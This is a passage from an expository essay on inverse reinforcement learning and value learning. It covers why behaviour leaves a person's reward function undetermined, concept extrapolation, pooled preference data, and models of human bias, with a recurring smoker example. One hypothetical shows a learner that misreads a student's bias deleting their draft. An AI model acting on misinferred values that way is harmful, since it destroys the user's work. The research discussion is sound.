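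De Font-Reaulx states the general problem formally. He represents a value as a pair ⟨o, v⟩, where o is an outcome and v is how good the person would judge it to be on encountering it. People can therefore have values about things they have never thought of. An outcome is a set of fully specified possible worlds. A person's pairs together form a function V, and V′ is the AI's estimate of it. The person's behaviour can reveal only a part of V, called S. Even if V′ matches V on all of S, what V′ assigns to other outcomes is still undetermined.

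His remedy is to infer values from other values, which would let Mara's assistant score an unfamiliar nicotine spray. The inference also works backwards. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having the flu. An observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, and would then have no reason to expect her to lose interest in the shot if she turned out to be immune.

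Applied to airspace, the method starts from why an owner wanted control of the air. Suppose the owner values peace and quiet at 10. If low flights would raise the chance of losing it by 0.4, keeping them out is worth 4. If high flights would raise that chance by only 0.001, keeping them out is worth 0.01, and a small benefit from air travel outweighs it. The owner then prefers to control only the bottom of the column of air instead of all of it.

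De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with argument and neuroscience on how brains compute value, but he reports no experiment, so we don't know how well a machine could recover such reasons from real people. His set-up also assumes an answer to the pointers problem. If an outcome is a set of fully specified worlds, then "Mara keeps her friendship" has to include or exclude every possible world, even those in which her friend has become a computer simulation, and her concept of friendship may not determine whether those worlds count.

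### When a concept has only one extension

Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation addresses concepts that break down in this way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he calls it "model splintering" when the features behind a goal break down, and "concept extrapolation" when the goal is extended past that point. The changes range from repainting a car, which is obviously still a car, to adopting a new theory of physics.

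One of Armstrong's test cases is a set of pictures in which smiling faces carry the word "happy" and unsmiling faces the word "sad". An AI rewarded for "happy" pictures needn't distinguish the face from the word until it can edit the text and write "happy" under a miserable face. Armstrong's group published a benchmark that requires an AI to notice when the face and the word no longer match, and to produce several possible interpretations of its reward. Another experiment uses training pictures of two stacked handwritten digits, always both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an AI could classify these pictures by any curve of either digit. Unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one show the AI which features can vary independently, but not which feature its designers cared about.

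Armstrong also sketched a formalism that represents a model as a set of features with a probability distribution over their values. To compare two models, one translates between their features and checks whether their predictions agree. For a gas with one type of atom, the ideal gas laws statistically summarize the atoms' motion, and the newer atomic model refines the older one. With several types of atom, the predictions can disagree, which exposes an error in the older model. Armstrong isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking, since it can describe both extrapolations that succeed and ones that fail.

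Armstrong thinks an extension tends to be unique when the old concept already roughly approximated something simple. Physics has many examples, such as energy before and after relativity. But the old concept of "temperature" split into two: a quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Armstrong thinks that if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, deciding who has human rights would have been much harder. He regards the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension, although it went beyond what the writers intended. He also doubts that people who started again from their instincts about fairness would arrive at the same idea of legal equality.

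When several extensions remain, he suggests mixing them cautiously, with diminishing returns, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one option scores 10 under one extension and 0.1 under the other, while a second option scores 3 under both. Adding the scores favours the first option, 10.1 to 6, but adding their natural logarithms favours the second, about 2.2 to 0.

Filan objects that no compromise is possible between some extensions. His behaviour so far fits a wish for a high bank balance, but it fits equally well a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. From then on, the two wishes are exact opposites. Armstrong replies that a learner should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's words or behaviour hints at them, and he calls the cautious mixture a placeholder that won't work for directly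 opposed values. The reply is sensible about bank balances, but it relies on knowing which changes are relevant. Armstrong accepts that people use human judgement to tell that the loss of consciousness is relevant and a longer blockchain is not, and a learner would need that judgement before it could apply his rule.

Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, made a similar objection to an earlier plan of Armstrong's. The plan starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make within their own mental models, and generalises them into rankings of all possible universes. Armstrong thought standard machine learning should be able to do this. Dai answered that he values the existence of positive conscious experiences but can't say whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He considers this a very hard philosophical problem that no amount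 of curve-fitting to his existing preferences would solve. He suggested studying what people do when they reason philosophically, and perhaps teaching an AI to do it.

Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this. He placed the problem at an earlier stage of his plan, symbol grounding, which connects the concepts in a person's head with things in the world. For this stage, he relied on a concept's connotations, the other things that normally vary along with it. He conjectured in the interview, but said he hadn't proved, that if an AI learns from videos of happy people, the videos themselves will best explain its reward, with real human happiness not far behind and well ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

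Moving the problem to another stage leaves Dai's question unanswered. Even if the conjecture is true, it helps a learner identify happiness in people, whose smiles, words and hormones usually go together. Dai asked about systems in which they may not. Armstrong recognises that connotations can break down far from ordinary experience, and would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations and slightly penalise ambiguous ones. That gives an AI some reason not to create a system that might or might not be conscious, but no guidance on how to treat one that already exists.

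## Why a perfectly rational person's choices leave the reward function open

Suppose a Markov reward can express everything Mara cares about, she and her assistant describe the world in the same way, and she never makes a mistake. The assistant still can't work out her reward function, even if it watches her for ever. Ng and Russell, who defined the task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, recognised that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. A reward of 1 for whatever Mara does in each state, and 0 for anything else, also fits her behaviour.

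Ng and Russell proposed a way to choose among the rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes it as a maximum-margin rule that selects the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the most. This excludes the zero reward, but it is only a tie-breaker, because nothing about Mara implies that the reward with the widest margin is hers.

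### Potential shaping

Degenerate rewards are easy to reject on sight. Potential shaping produces alternatives that can look entirely reasonable. It assigns any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and changes the reward to

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s' is the next state and γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms, once discounted, are

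- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each step cancels the second term of the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. The total reward of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of plans stays the same. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

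Mara's evening has three states: after dinner, after the cigarette, and in bed, where the evening ends. After dinner, she can smoke and then go to bed, or go straight to bed for a reward of 0. In this example, γ is 0.9 and only the state "after the cigarette" has a potential.

| Potential | Reward for smoking | Reward for going to bed afterwards | Total for smoking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
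| 0 | 3 | −2 | 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2 |
| −5 | −1.5 | 3 | −1.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.2 |
| 20 | 21 | −22 | 21 − 0.9 × 22 = 1.2 |

In the first row, Mara enjoys the cigarette and suffers for it afterwards. In the second, she dislikes the cigarette but enjoys the calm that follows. All three reward functions make smoking the better plan by the same margin, so an observer can't tell which one is hers from what she does in the evenings.

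### What each behavioural model leaves open

How much remains open depends on the behavioural model, which is the learner's assumption about how a person's reward function produces their choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out for the three standard models. The first assumes that people always choose optimally. The second is the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more probable. The third, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their total reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random. Skalse and Abate suggest that this third model may suit people with limited reasoning ability, who avoid plans that a small mistake would ruin. Such a person might take a direct train even if a route with two changes is slightly faster when every connection works.

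Besides shaping, a change called S'-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state, also alters the reward function without altering a perfectly rational person's choices. It moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose Mara sometimes smokes outside her office, and half the time a friend is there. If a cigarette with the friend is worth 4 to her and a cigarette alone is worth 0, going outside is worth 2 on average. It's also worth 2 if she doesn't care about the friend and every cigarette is worth 2. Staying at her desk is worth 1, so she goes outside in either case. S'-redistribution can also change the reward for impossible results by any amount.

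| Behavioural model | Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same | What the learner can still rely on in the same environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | The best policies |
| Boltzmann | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximal causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

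Random choices reveal more than perfect ones because their frequencies indicate how much better one action is than another, not only which is best. To use this information, the learner must know how random the choices are, which is set by β in the Boltzmann formula. If the learner has the wrong β, it gets the scale of the rewards wrong, though the rewards still rank policies correctly.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) consider rewards that depend only on the state and the action. With n states and k actions, such a reward has n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state sum to 1, so a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined, one for each state. A state's value is the total a person can expect from there on. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can choose any value for each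 state, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed behaviour. A person's choices in a state show which action is better there, but not how good it is to be in that state.

Recent work has extended this result to more general settings without removing the ambiguity. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of the formula for policies that change over time. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers much more general state and action spaces, and adds that the reward is also open wherever the observed person never goes. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is", except that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if the transition probabilities meet a certain condition and the reward depends only on the state.

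### When the ambiguity matters

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Skalse and Abate conclude from this that the ambiguity of the two noisy models is harmless if the learner acts in the environment where it observed the person. Mara's assistant can therefore use any of the three reward functions in the table to plan her evenings at home without choosing a worse plan as a result.

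The optimal model gives a weaker guarantee even in the environment where the choices were observed. If Mara always orders the usual cigarettes when all three orders are available, the assistant doesn't know whether she would prefer patches or the half order if the shop couldn't fill her usual order. Skalse and Abate proved that gaps of this kind exist in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. Also, if Mara finds two options equally good but always takes the first, an observer who assumes only that she chooses optimally can't tell whether the second is as good or worse.

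Acting in a different environment is much riskier. Suppose Mara changes jobs, and her friend is never outside the new office. If she used to go outside to see the friend, a cigarette there is now worth 0 to her, and she should stay at her desk. If she went for the cigarette, it is still worth 2, and she should go. Everything she did at the old office fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it whether she should go outside at the new one.

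Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right. The grid is slippery at first, so an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward function gives 1 for each result. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions reverse these signs for leftward moves, every action on the slippery grid has the same average reward under either function. When the grid stops being slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

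They proved a general version of this result. It applies if redistribution doesn't change the behaviour a model predicts and the transition probabilities change in at least one state. Then, whatever behaviour the learner observed, some pairs of reward functions that fit it disagree in the new environment by the maximum on Skalse and Abate's scale, or arbitrarily close to it. The scale runs from 0, for rewards that rank every policy the same way, to 1. The result applies to all three standard models.

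Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem. Suppose the assistant plans Mara's evenings with a factor of 0.99, which gives more weight to how she will feel afterwards. With the reward in the first row of the table, smoking is still worth 3 − 1.98 = 1.02, so the assistant buys cigarettes. With the third row's reward, smoking is worth 21 − 21.78 = −0.78, so the assistant doesn't buy them. Shaping leaves the best choices unchanged under any transition probabilities, but only if the discount factor stays the same.

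These theorems describe the worst case, which requires strange rewards when the environment barely changes. If the chance of meeting the friend fell only from 0.50 to 0.49, Mara's best action would change if she valued a cigarette with the friend at 200 and a cigarette alone at −196, since the average would fall from 2 to about −2. Few people would find these values plausible, and Skalse and Abate note that learners can do better if the true reward is probably simple and they look for simple rewards. But simplicity doesn't help much with the new job, because wanting company and wanting a cigarette are both ordinary motives, and the assistant has to know which one Mara has.

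### Watching the same person in several environments

Observing agents in different environments can also help identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that the policies of two agents with the same reward function identify it up to a constant, if their discount factors or transition probabilities differ enough. The proof assumes that both agents follow the maximal causal entropy model and that the amount of randomness in their choices is known.

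Suppose, for example, that Mara's choices are random enough to make her odds of smoking exp(1.2) to 1, so that she smokes on 77 per cent of evenings under every reward in the table. Suppose the assistant also observes her on holiday, when she thinks less about the morning and her discount factor falls to 0.5. Under the first reward, smoking is then worth 3 − 1 = 2, and she smokes on 88 per cent of evenings. Under the second it is worth 0, and she smokes on half of them. Under the third it is worth 10, and she smokes on almost all of them. If the assistant sees her smoke on 88 per cent of holiday evenings, only the first reward fits.

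If her discount factor had fallen only to 0.89, she would smoke on 77.2 per cent of evenings under the first reward and 76.3 per cent under the second, and telling the two rewards apart would take thousands of evenings of observation. Cao and colleagues warn that identification is unstable when the equations from the two environments are nearly the same, because small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the inferred reward.

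*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that an engineer can run. With n states and two environments, there are 2n unknown state values. Both environments must imply the same reward for every state and action, which gives a set of linear equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, leaving only one degree of freedom.

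Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of environments is enough to determine the reward function if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the person's actions and everything else in the model. The weather is an example. Mara's choices can show whether she prefers to smoke in the rain or in the sun, but they can't show how much she likes sunshine in itself, because nothing she does changes the weather. This doesn't affect predictions about her ordinary evenings, but it matters if her assistant can book her a week in Spain, because her choices at home don't show how much she would value the extra sunshine.

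*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an efficient algorithm for a learner that can observe a person in any environment it chooses. The number of environments the learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Nobody can arrange Mara's life this freely, but the paper also considers learners with a restricted choice of environments and only a few demonstrations.

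Other researchers aim for less than the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which two people's behaviour is enough to train an optimal agent for a third environment, even though it doesn't fully determine the reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to games. One fixed pair of policies may not determine a player's reward, so the method searches for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses.

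All these methods assume that the reward function stays the same across environments. Cao's and Rolland's results also assume that it depends only on the state and the action. At Mara's old office, "smoke outside" had an average reward of 2. If she went outside to be with her friend, the average at the new office is 0, and a learner that treats the 2 as fixed starts from a false assumption. The model's states and actions have to record whatever she cares about, including whether the friend is there.

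### Comparing whole trajectories and gambles

Questions can separate motives that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish. If the assistant asks Mara whether she would rather smoke alone or stay at her desk, she will choose the desk if she usually goes outside for her friend. Otherwise, she will choose the cigarette. The question specifies the outcome of each option, so redistributing reward across possible outcomes can't average out the difference.

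Gambles also show the size of a preference, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Suppose Mara finds staying at her desk exactly as good as a gamble with a 1/4 chance of a cigarette with her friend and a 3/4 chance of a cigarette alone. This fits values of 1 for the desk, 4 for the cigarette with her friend and 0 for the cigarette alone, since 1/4 × 4 = 1. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions rank all gambles over trajectories from the same starting state the same way, they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. This rules out redistribution, so the learnt reward can be used under new transition probabilities, provided that the discount factor stays the same.

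Short clips, like those that Christiano and colleagues showed people, can also reveal some of the shaping. Over n steps, shaping adds γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which can differ between clips that start or end in different states. A comparison reveals this difference if the judge considers only the rewards inside the clip. A judge who also imagines what happens next adds back the value of the final state, which may cancel the difference.

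The full theorem requires answers about every conceivable gamble, including many Mara will never face, and it requires her to know what she would prefer. Her behaviour at the old office at least provided evidence from choices she really made.

### Pooled answers from different people

Developers often combine comparisons from many people without recording who gave which answer. This creates a separate ambiguity, even if every person has a definite ranking and always reports it correctly.

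Suppose two groups of smokers compare the assistant's three possible orders. In the first group, half rank the usual cigarettes first, the half order second and patches last, and the other half rank them in reverse. In the second group, half rank the half order first, the usual cigarettes second and patches last, and the other half reverse that. Every pair of options splits evenly in both groups, so the comparison data are identical. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to either group therefore gives all three orders the same score, even though the half order is everyone's second choice in the first group, and half the people's favourite and the other half's last choice in the second.

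More comparisons of the same kind don't help. In their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that pairwise answers cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. Such rankings would separate the two groups of smokers immediately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise answers can be insufficient when groups differ and call for richer feedback.

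*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) restates a proof that anonymous comparisons don't determine even the average reward across people. Suppose 60 per cent of people score option A higher than option B by 2, and the other 40 per cent score B higher by 10. On average B is ahead by 2.8. But under the Bradley–Terry model A wins about 53 per cent of comparisons, because even an enormous preference can only bring one person's probability of choosing B close to 1. A would win the same share if everyone scored it about 0.11 higher than B. The paper also finds that when people's preferences differ, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, follows the Borda count. This ranks each option by how often it would beat the others, and so ignores how strongly anyone feels.

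Disagreement may also come from people who have no preference but must answer anyway. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous binary answers cannot separate these forced choices from stable differences between people, even with a better estimator. It compares such data with repeated answers from the same person and with answers that allow abstention. If half of a group always picks the cigarettes and the other half always picks the patches, everyone will give the same answer when asked twice, whereas only half will if everyone is choosing at random.

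One person's data can have the same problem. A learner that pools Mara's 30 evenings with her ten morning answers, without noting the time, counts 23 choices for smoking and 17 against. With β = 1, it infers that smoking is worth about 0.3 more to her than not smoking, a mild preference that she shows neither in the evening nor in the morning.

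## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

Mara's choices wouldn't determine her reward function even if she always planned perfectly. Like everyone, though, she forgets things, misjudges them and gives in to temptation. A learner that doesn't know how well she plans therefore faces a deeper ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what such a learner can find out from a person's behaviour.

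### Any reward function fits any behaviour

This model describes a person in two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases, habits and slips. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, π = p(R).

The learner has to infer the person's reward function R but observes only their policy π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the learner knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never come up. The learner can then predict every action, so it would learn nothing from watching for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

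Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose Mara smokes on evenings when her craving is strong, goes for a walk on other evenings, and says every morning that she wants to quit smoking. At least three accounts of her fit this behavior perfectly.

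| What she wants | How she plans | Why she smokes | Why she says she wants to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To smoke | Well | She enjoys it | It keeps her family from nagging |
| To stop | Badly | The craving defeats her plan | She means it |
| Nothing | By rote | The craving sets off a routine | The remark is a routine too |

Observing a perfect planner in a new environment can help to distinguish between its possible motives, but a new environment doesn't help here. If the price of cigarettes doubles and Mara smokes half as often, all three accounts can explain the change. On the first, she is being thrifty; on the second, the higher price strengthens her resolve; and on the third, she has a different routine for expensive cigarettes.

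The assistant can't protect itself by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and others derived for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the learner follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible loss, because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose the best thing the assistant could do for Mara is worth 1 and the worst is worth −1, so the largest possible loss is 2. A plan worth v has a loss of 1 − v. If her real reward function is the exact reverse, the same plan is worth −v and has a loss of 1 + v. The two losses add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

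### Why simplicity doesn't rescue the learner

A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy for cheats of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then show that three absurd pairs do very well by this measure:

- The indifferent planner with a reward of 0 for everything. Mara wants nothing, and the planner simply contains her policy.
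- The greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Mara does in each state and 0 for anything else. She wants exactly what she does.
- The anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She does the thing she likes least at every moment of her life.

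In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function produces Mara's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs is the policy plus a few extra lines of code, such as a loop that finds the highest-scoring action, so all three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

A sensible account of Mara is probably longer. Suppose an absurd pair needs 20 bits beyond her policy and the sensible pair needs 120. If each extra bit halves a pair's initial weight, the sensible pair starts with about 1/10³⁰ of the absurd pair's weight. In Sezener's proposal, a longer program could make up for a lower initial weight by predicting Mara's actions better. Here both pairs predict her actions perfectly, so observing more of them doesn't change the ratio.

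Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a sensible pair needs many extra bits. Such a pair has to state the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. What counts as sensible also depends on who is judging. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument. A sensible pair therefore seems to contain information about the judge that isn't in Mara's policy.

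The sign-reversed pair doesn't depend on this argument. Start with the sensible account, whatever it is, and reverse the sign of every reward. Then replace the planner p with −p, which reverses the signs again before it plans. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

If the original account was that Mara wants to stop smoking and plans badly, the new one is that she wants to smoke and her planner pursues, badly, the opposite of what she wants. The new account differs by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length of a program. So even a learner that had avoided the absurd pairs could not use simplicity to justify preferring Mara's values to their exact opposite.

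### How far the argument reaches

The weakest point of the argument is the choice of programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which a few operations, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, take little code. Ordinary programming languages fit that description, but nobody has specified how short the code must be, so the results are only semi-formal. I doubt that the loophole helps a designer much, because designing a language that makes sensible pairs short requires already knowing which pairs are sensible.

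Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well would not exclude the greedy pair. That pair seems to need to run Mara's whole policy once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a short piece of code can detect this case and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but not a new pair that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

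A better objection is that a planner describes what Mara would do with any reward function, but her behaviour shows only what she does with the one she has. Under the indifferent planner, she would go on smoking even if she came to hate it. A learner could test that by watching her pursue another goal, such as a high score in a game. But it would have to assume that she wants the high score and that she plans her evenings the same way she plays the game.

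Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats anything Bob is likely to have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and judges from his manner that his hand is better. Both explanations fit her call, although their reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read the program that Alice runs, and it estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when that chance was above one half, it would be clear that she wants the money.

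That conclusion assumes that the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A brain has no labelled variables, so someone reading a scan has to decide which activity is a belief, which is a desire and which is neither. Definitions that start from a person's mental models are attempts to use this internal evidence. Speech raises a similar problem. Mara's morning remarks are actions, so her policy already includes them and the theorem covers them. To give them more weight than her smoking, the assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say after a night's sleep.

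Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They connect the result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, yet people judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give an example that nobody would think to write down: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and isn't enjoying it. They think a complete list would be far too complex to write by hand. They also suspect that programmers add some of these assumptions without noticing, whenever they correct an "obvious" error in the data.

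### Building in a particular bias

The most direct way to supply an assumption is to specify the mistake in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Its motivating example is someone like Mara, who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. It points out that a model could predict this person's behavior well without identifying what that person values.

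Hyperbolic discounting can explain, with a single set of values, why Mara resolves in the morning not to smoke and then smokes in the evening. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 to her, waking up without having smoked is worth 16, k is 1, and each half-day adds 1 to the delay. In the morning, the cigarette is half a day away and counts for 10/2 = 5, while waking up without having smoked is a full day away and counts for 16/3, or about 5.3, so she wants to abstain. In the evening, the cigarette is available at once and counts for 10, while waking up without having smoked is half a day away and counts for 16/2 = 8, so she smokes.

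Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive agent, who expects to keep to the plan, from a sophisticated one, who foresees the temptation. In their simulation, Alice, who is naive, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, strength of discounting, amount of random error and type (naive or sophisticated), and uses Bayes' rule to find which best explain the route.

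In one test, the agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A learner that did not account for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, because the detour on the second trip looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also said that the agent preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to the model's figure but also compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people make the same inference.

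In two other experiments, people explained single trips. In one, 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had preferred the café before, and they rated temptation as the best explanation. In the other, 71 participants didn't have that background, and they more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop over another. The model ranked the explanations similarly.

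These comparisons test whether the model agrees with human judges, who bring their own normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues listed finding another standard as a priority for further work. The model also assumes that undiscounted values are the real ones, so it treats the 10 and the 16 as what Mara wants and the discounting as her mistake. Someone who thought her evening self's preferences counted equally could accept every number above and still decide to order the cigarettes.

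### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for a paper, works through the night and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

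Shah and colleagues looked for assumptions just strong enough to avoid the result of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since a sign-reversed planner could do the same. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

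They tested both on twelve simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids, each with rewards on seven squares. Some demonstrators were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the twelve also made random errors in their choices. A neural network stood in for the planner, and each run had 8,000 demonstrations. The score is the reward earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

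| Learner | Average over all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Noisily optimal demonstrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network starts near optimal, then learns planner and rewards together | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
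| Network learns planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning method, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because the network planned less accurately than an exact method. The exact method usually scored above 95 per cent on demonstrators without random error, even when its assumption about their biases was wrong. But it did very badly on several demonstrators with random error, and its average score was well below those of the two successful learning methods.

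On new grids, the network that learned everything from scratch predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly 72 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the network that started near optimal. It was also more accurate on the other noise-free demonstrators. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, earning the same 2.6 per cent for every demonstrator, perhaps because the network had encoded the behaviour entirely in the planner, much as the indifferent planner does. This is the clearest example of something the theorem allows, a model that predicts behaviour well but infers useless values.

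### When the assumed bias is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a wider range of biases by altering the equation that a rational agent uses to compute the value of each state. Replacing the best action with a noisy choice gives a Boltzmann agent, changing the transition probabilities gives an optimist or a pessimist, and ignoring rewards beyond a certain point gives a short-sighted agent. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's reward function. Measuring it would require assumptions about the person's biases, and the experiment wouldn't reveal whether those assumptions were wrong.

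Biased behaviour was in many cases more informative about what a person wants than rational behaviour, if the learner knew the bias. In small random environments, every type of bias except one modelled on prospect theory, which concerns how people weigh gains against losses, had some setting that made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. Suppose smoking is so harmful that a perfectly rational Mara would refuse every cigarette whether she enjoyed smoking or not. A learner could not tell from her refusals whether she enjoyed it. A short-sighted Mara smokes only if she enjoys it, so a learner that knows she is short-sighted can treat her smoking as evidence that she does.

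A driving simulation showed the same effect. The learner watched drivers merge into traffic and had to infer which of four reward functions each driver had. Its remaining uncertainty was measured by log loss, which is about 1.386 for a learner that knows nothing. After watching drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the learner still had a loss of 1.383, because they drove in much the same way whatever they wanted. With drivers who planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, about what it would be if their driving had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

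The advantage disappeared when the learner had the wrong model. Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational could produce worse estimates than keeping the initial probabilities. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even a learner that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another did better.

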